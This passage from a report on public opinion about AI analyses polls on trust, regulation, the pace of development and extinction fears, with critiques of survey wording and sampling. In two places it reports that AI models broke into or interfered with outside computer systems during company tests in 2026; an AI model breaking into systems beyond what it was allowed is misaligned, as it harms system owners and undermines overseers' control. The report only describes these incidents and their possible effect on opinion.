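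Fear for jobs can only be part of the explanation. McClain and Park found that 73 percent of adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61 percent in 2024. But that share also rose from 66 to 74 percent among people aged 30 to 49, whose overall concern rose by only 4 points, and it rose slightly among those aged 50 to 64, whose concern fell.

### Using AI without trusting it

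People have been using AI more while trusting it less. Gillespie and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2024, the share of employees across the 17 countries who said their organization used AI rose from 34 to 71 percent, and the share who used it themselves at work rose from 54 to 67 percent. The first increase may be somewhat inflated because the question changed. In 2022 employees could answer yes, no or don't know, while in 2024 they rated how much their organization used AI, which makes it easier to report a little use.

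Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49 percent of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024. Pew changed the question between those surveys, but the share of adults using ChatGPT, which it measured with the same wording each time, rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 34 percent in 2025.

Gillespie and colleagues think the two trends are connected because people noticed more of AI tools' mistakes as they used them more. The evidence from their surveys is mixed. Average self-reported knowledge of AI did not change between the waves, though it should probably have risen if people were learning about AI's limits. But the two countries where knowledge rose most, Brazil and Estonia, were also among the five where worry rose most. Within the 2024 survey, people who used AI more trusted it more (correlation 0.48), but this could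 be because people who trust a tool are more likely to start using it.

A simpler explanation is that using AI requires less trust than the surveys measure. In Ipsos's polling, 63 percent of people said they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway. That answer doesn't require much distrust, since a careful user might say the same of a search engine or a newspaper. People can also find AI useful and still expect it to harm society. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30 percent of American adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5 percent thought they hurt it. But 40 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 16 percent who expected a positive one.

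People can also act as if they trust AI more than they say they do. Two-thirds of employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on AI output without evaluating it. Under the researchers' definition, these employees made themselves vulnerable to the system, though they may have done so more from haste than from confidence.

### Trust in the companies

Edelman's yearly figures measure trust in companies and industries. Jones (2026) reports in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* that trust in technology companies fell by 3 percentage points worldwide going into 2026. Trust in nearly every other institution fell too, including education, health care and financial services, so AI may not have had much to do with the drop. China was one of the few countries where trust in technology companies rose. Trust in these companies is about 30 points lower in the United States than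 in China, and the gap is wider for AI companies.

Trust in a company and trust in its product can change independently. A person might rely on a chatbot's answers every day and still doubt that its maker will protect their data or treat its workers well. A scandal over a chief executive could lower trust in the company without making people think the chatbot is less accurate. Edelman's 3-point fall is therefore weak evidence about trust in AI systems, and it covers only one year.

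### After the incidents of 2026

Between July and October 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into or interfered with outside computer systems during tests. The Melbourne–KPMG fieldwork ended in January 2025 and Edelman's in November 2025. Pew's latest survey on concern ran from June 22 to 28, 2026, just before the first incident, so none of the three can show whether the incidents changed opinion. Pew's next survey should provide the clearest comparison, because Pew measured concern immediately beforehand and has kept the same wording since 2022.

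## Do people want AI regulated, and do they trust anyone to do it?

Most people want AI regulated, and many doubt that their government will do it well. Reports on public opinion often merge four separate questions: whether AI needs regulation, whether the present rules are enough, whom people trust to regulate it, and whether companies should slow down or stop. The Melbourne–KPMG survey has the strongest evidence on the first two questions, and Pew has the strongest on trust in regulators. Nearly all the polling on slowing down comes from the United States.

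### Is regulation needed?

Gillespie and colleagues found that 70 percent of people think AI regulation is needed, 17 percent think it is not, and 13 percent are unsure. The share who want it ranges from 48 percent in India, the only country without a majority, to 86 percent in Finland. In the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the figure was 71 percent each time, although worry about AI rose by 13 points.

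Younger and richer people are less keen on regulation. Among high earners, 54 percent think it is needed, compared with at least 72 percent of everyone else. The survey may understate demand for regulation in emerging economies, because its samples there contain too many graduates, who tend to earn more.

The usual worry about a question like this is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey states. "Regulation of AI is needed" is a mild statement that mentions no costs, so respondents without a firm opinion can easily agree with it. The survey shows some signs of this. In Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, most people agreed that regulation is needed, and most also agreed that there is already too much of it. Someone could sensibly hold both views, for example by wanting fewer but better rules, but acquiescence would produce the same answers.

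It is less clear that acquiescence raised the 70 percent figure. Gillespie and colleagues report an average score of 2.6 for this question in 2024, on what appears to be their usual scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). If 71 percent of people had chosen 5 or higher, the average would have been at least 3.8. They therefore probably reversed the scores, which is common when respondents rate a negative statement such as "regulation is not needed". If that is what people saw, acquiescence would have lowered the figure and would help explain why India came last, since most Indians agreed with the survey's other statements about regulation.

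### Are the present rules enough?

On average, 43 percent of people agreed with each of four statements about current safeguards, such as that the law helps ensure AI is safe to use. Gillespie and colleagues stress that a majority, 57 percent, disagreed or were unsure. As with trust, the headline depends on how unsure people are counted. Only 38 percent disagreed, so more people think the safeguards are adequate than inadequate.

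Opinion is much clearer in the United States, where 29 percent agree that the safeguards are adequate and 54 percent disagree. The share who agree is 37 percent across advanced economies, 55 percent across emerging ones and 73 percent in India.

Few respondents could have been judging actual laws, because 83 percent did not know of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. In the Czech Republic only 5 percent knew of one, even though the European Union had already adopted its AI Act, which applies there. People's answers about safeguards may therefore reflect how safe AI seems, or how well run their country is, more than the content of the rules.

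A differently worded American question gives a similar result. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* describes a survey of 1,330 adults that the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center ran in February and March 2026. It asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI, and 65 percent answered too little, 26 percent about the right amount and 8 percent too much. The tendency to agree with survey statements can't explain this result, because the question didn't ask people to agree with one. Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive impact, 43 percent said the government had done too little.

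The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the figure as 68 percent in June and July, an increase small enough to be due to chance. By then, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans held this view.

### Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

Gillespie and colleagues asked who should regulate AI, and majorities endorsed every option. International law came first with 76 percent, followed by joint regulation by industry and government (71 percent), government or existing regulators (69 percent), the AI industry itself (65 percent) and a dedicated AI regulator (64 percent). Respondents rated each option separately, so they could endorse several. Support for industry is lower when people have to choose. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 62 percent of American voters preferred government-led safety standards and 24 percent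 preferred company-led ones.

People can want governments to regulate AI without trusting them to do it well. Poushter and colleagues asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53 percent trusted the European Union, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. Trust in people's own country ranged from 22 percent in Greece to 89 percent in India. Americans were split, with 44 percent trusting their country and 47 percent distrusting it.

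These answers seem to reflect mostly what people think of governments, not what they think of AI. Nearly nine in ten Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, though fewer than half had heard of it. Poushter and colleagues also found that people who have a better opinion of the EU, the United States or China in general are more likely to trust it on AI.

Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. Between the two surveys, the White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that the share lacking confidence rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans. The national figure rose only 5 points because the Republican decline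 partly offset the Democratic increase.

Trust in companies is little higher. In the same Pew survey, 59 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024. Carmichael reports that in the international 2025 Ipsos survey, 54 percent of people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and 48 percent trusted that companies using AI would protect their data. Ipsos's 2026 charts do not include the government question, so there is no newer figure.

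People can want AI regulated and doubt the regulator without contradicting themselves. In early 2026, 65 percent of Americans told Annenberg that the government had done too little, and 67 percent told Pew that they lacked confidence in it. Both surveys used randomly recruited panels in the same weeks. Because the two figures add up to 132 percent, roughly a third of Americans or more must have held both views. Many of them may well doubt the government because they think it has done too little.

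### Would better regulation make people trust AI?

Gillespie and colleagues argue that it would help, and they base this on a statistical model of their survey data. The model estimates how strongly each of four factors predicts trust when the other three are held constant:

| Factor | What it covers | Link to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Whether safeguards are adequate, and confidence in governments, companies, universities and hospitals to use AI in the public interest | 0.62 |
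| Benefits | Expected benefits of AI | 0.23 |
| Knowledge | Understanding of AI, skill in using it, and training | 0.11 |
| Risks | Concern about 13 possible harms | −0.08 |

If the numbers are standardized, as is usual in such models, a person who scores one standard deviation higher on institutions would score 0.62 standard deviations higher on trust. The four factors together explain 79 percent of the variation in trust, which is very high for a survey of attitudes.

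Part of the reason is probably that the model's measures of trust and institutions cover similar things. The measure of trust includes perceived trustworthiness, such as whether AI applications are "safe and secure to use". The measure of institutions includes whether there are enough safeguards to make the respondent comfortable with AI. Someone who thinks AI is safe will tend to agree with both. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, would strengthen the link further, because both measures use agree-or-disagree statements, whereas the questions on risk ask how concerned people are.

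Trust in AI could also shape people's views of the rules, since those who already trust AI have little reason to find the rules inadequate. Or people who trust authority in general may trust both the rules and the technology. Gillespie and colleagues write that causality "cannot and should not be inferred" from the data, though they call the four factors "drivers" of trust.

The changes between 2022 and 2024 give little support to the idea that regulation is the main way to raise trust. Willingness to rely on AI fell across the 17 countries, while the perceived adequacy of safeguards stayed the same. In Japan, where willingness fell most, people's opinion of the safeguards improved slightly. If better safeguards raised trust, countries where people grew happier with the safeguards should have done better on trust, but the published averages show a correlation of only about 0.3 between the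 two changes, and about 0.1 without South Korea. This test is rough and can't settle the matter, because it relies on 17 rounded averages and there are no comparable figures for confidence in institutions, the other half of the factor.

In the 2024 survey, 84 percent of respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if laws or policies governed its responsible use. Independent third-party assurance, the kind of service KPMG sells, ranked last of the eight safeguards the survey asked about, at 74 percent. But people are often poor at predicting their own reactions, and few would say that a safeguard makes them trust something less. A better test would measure the same people's trust in AI before and after a major AI law takes effect.

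### Should companies slow down or stop?

Neutrally worded polls find that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. About two-thirds said too quickly and 2 percent too slowly, with the rest split between "about right" and "not sure". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports similar results from a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. In that poll, 64 percent said too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow.

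Results vary more widely in other polls. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71 percent of Americans said AI is moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) puts the share at half of voters in September.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in another September poll that people who want AI to go more slowly do not necessarily want it to stop. Support for stopping depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 about banning AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The ban led 63 percent to 17 percent when the alternative was no regulation, but trailed 21 percent to 66 percent when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

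The institute's highest figures come from statements that voters could agree or disagree with:

- 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch.
- 84 percent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed.
- 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

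These statements are hard to reject. The one about Congress makes two claims, and none of the statements mentions a downside. When the institute used other question formats, support for federal oversight was between 59 and 78 percent. Acquiescence would produce such a difference, but the policies differ too, so it isn't possible to say how much it contributed.

The majority is smaller when the question is about companies building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that just over half of voters were opposed.

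### Are the questions leading?

Some of the AI Policy Institute's questions do seem to be worded in a way that favors caution. Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* describes an earlier poll in which 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans supported a "careful controlled approach", defined as preventing the release of tools that terrorists or foreign adversaries could exploit, over moving quickly to build the most powerful systems. In the June 2026 poll, the option for mandatory standards included preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while under the option for no regulation, users would be responsible for any illegal activity.

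The institute replies that it uses balanced wording, pairs most options with the strongest objection to them, and publishes every question in full. It also points to a 2023 test in which it had YouGov repeat some of its questions and got similar results. Because the wording was identical, the test supports the institute's choice of respondents but can't show whether the questions were fair.

The sample for the June 2026 poll also raises some doubt. The institute ran the poll itself, without YouGov, using opt-in panels from the sample supplier Cint. It found that 41 percent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and over. In Pew's random sample that same month, 55 percent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, nearly as many as in the oldest group. The questions and age groups differ a little, but the gap between the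 two polls' results for young people is large. Fake or careless respondents are one possible cause. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* tested three ways of screening them out of a sample from Cint's marketplace and found that none was an easy fix.

Other pollsters have faced similar criticism. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accuses the research firm Blue Rose of "leading questions and false choices" in a survey on AI and jobs, but accepts that the public's underlying anxieties are real. The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal moves to override state AI laws, says it made its questions as neutral as possible and still found that most Americans want robust regulation. Several of its respondents complained that the survey favored the AI industry.

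The neutral polls support the institute's general finding that Americans want more caution and more government action, but its figures above 80 percent probably overstate how settled those opinions are.

### Do people think AI could end humanity?

Since 2023 YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In the first poll, of 20,810 adults, 19 percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). YouGov asked again in November 2023. MarketingProfs reports the late 2024 result, and YouGov reports the 2025 results.

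| Date | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

Concern fell after the first wave of publicity about ChatGPT and then recovered, but by mid-2025 it had not risen overall. The last increase is barely larger than chance would normally produce.

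People may say they are "concerned" about extinction because they think it is likely, or because it would be terrible even if it is very unlikely. YouGov also found that 41 percent of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That category includes nuclear weapons as well as AI, so one might expect a much higher figure than for AI alone. People seem to be expressing general unease more than estimating a probability.

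Asking about likelihood gives a lower number. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Either many of the 27 percent do not believe it very firmly, or they think politics can do little about it.

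Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a much higher figure for September 2026, when 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. A "potential threat" is a weaker claim than "the end of the human race", but the poll also came after AI models had broken into outside computer systems during tests that summer. Without an earlier poll using the same words, we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from those incidents. About the same share of Americans thought AI was moving too fast in September as in February, which suggests that the incidents did not greatly change opinion on that point.

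The Melbourne–KPMG survey can neither confirm nor refute any of these results, because none of its 13 risks mentions humans losing control of AI or dying out. Most are familiar harms such as hacking, misinformation, job loss, bias and loss of privacy, and the closest to catastrophe are "system failure" and "manipulation or harmful use". Three-quarters of respondents were answering about a specific use such as medical diagnosis or hiring, where a question about extinction would have seemed odd. The small coefficient for risk in the survey's model of trust means that concern about these 13 harms adds little to the prediction of trust. It does not show whether people who fear a catastrophe trust AI less.
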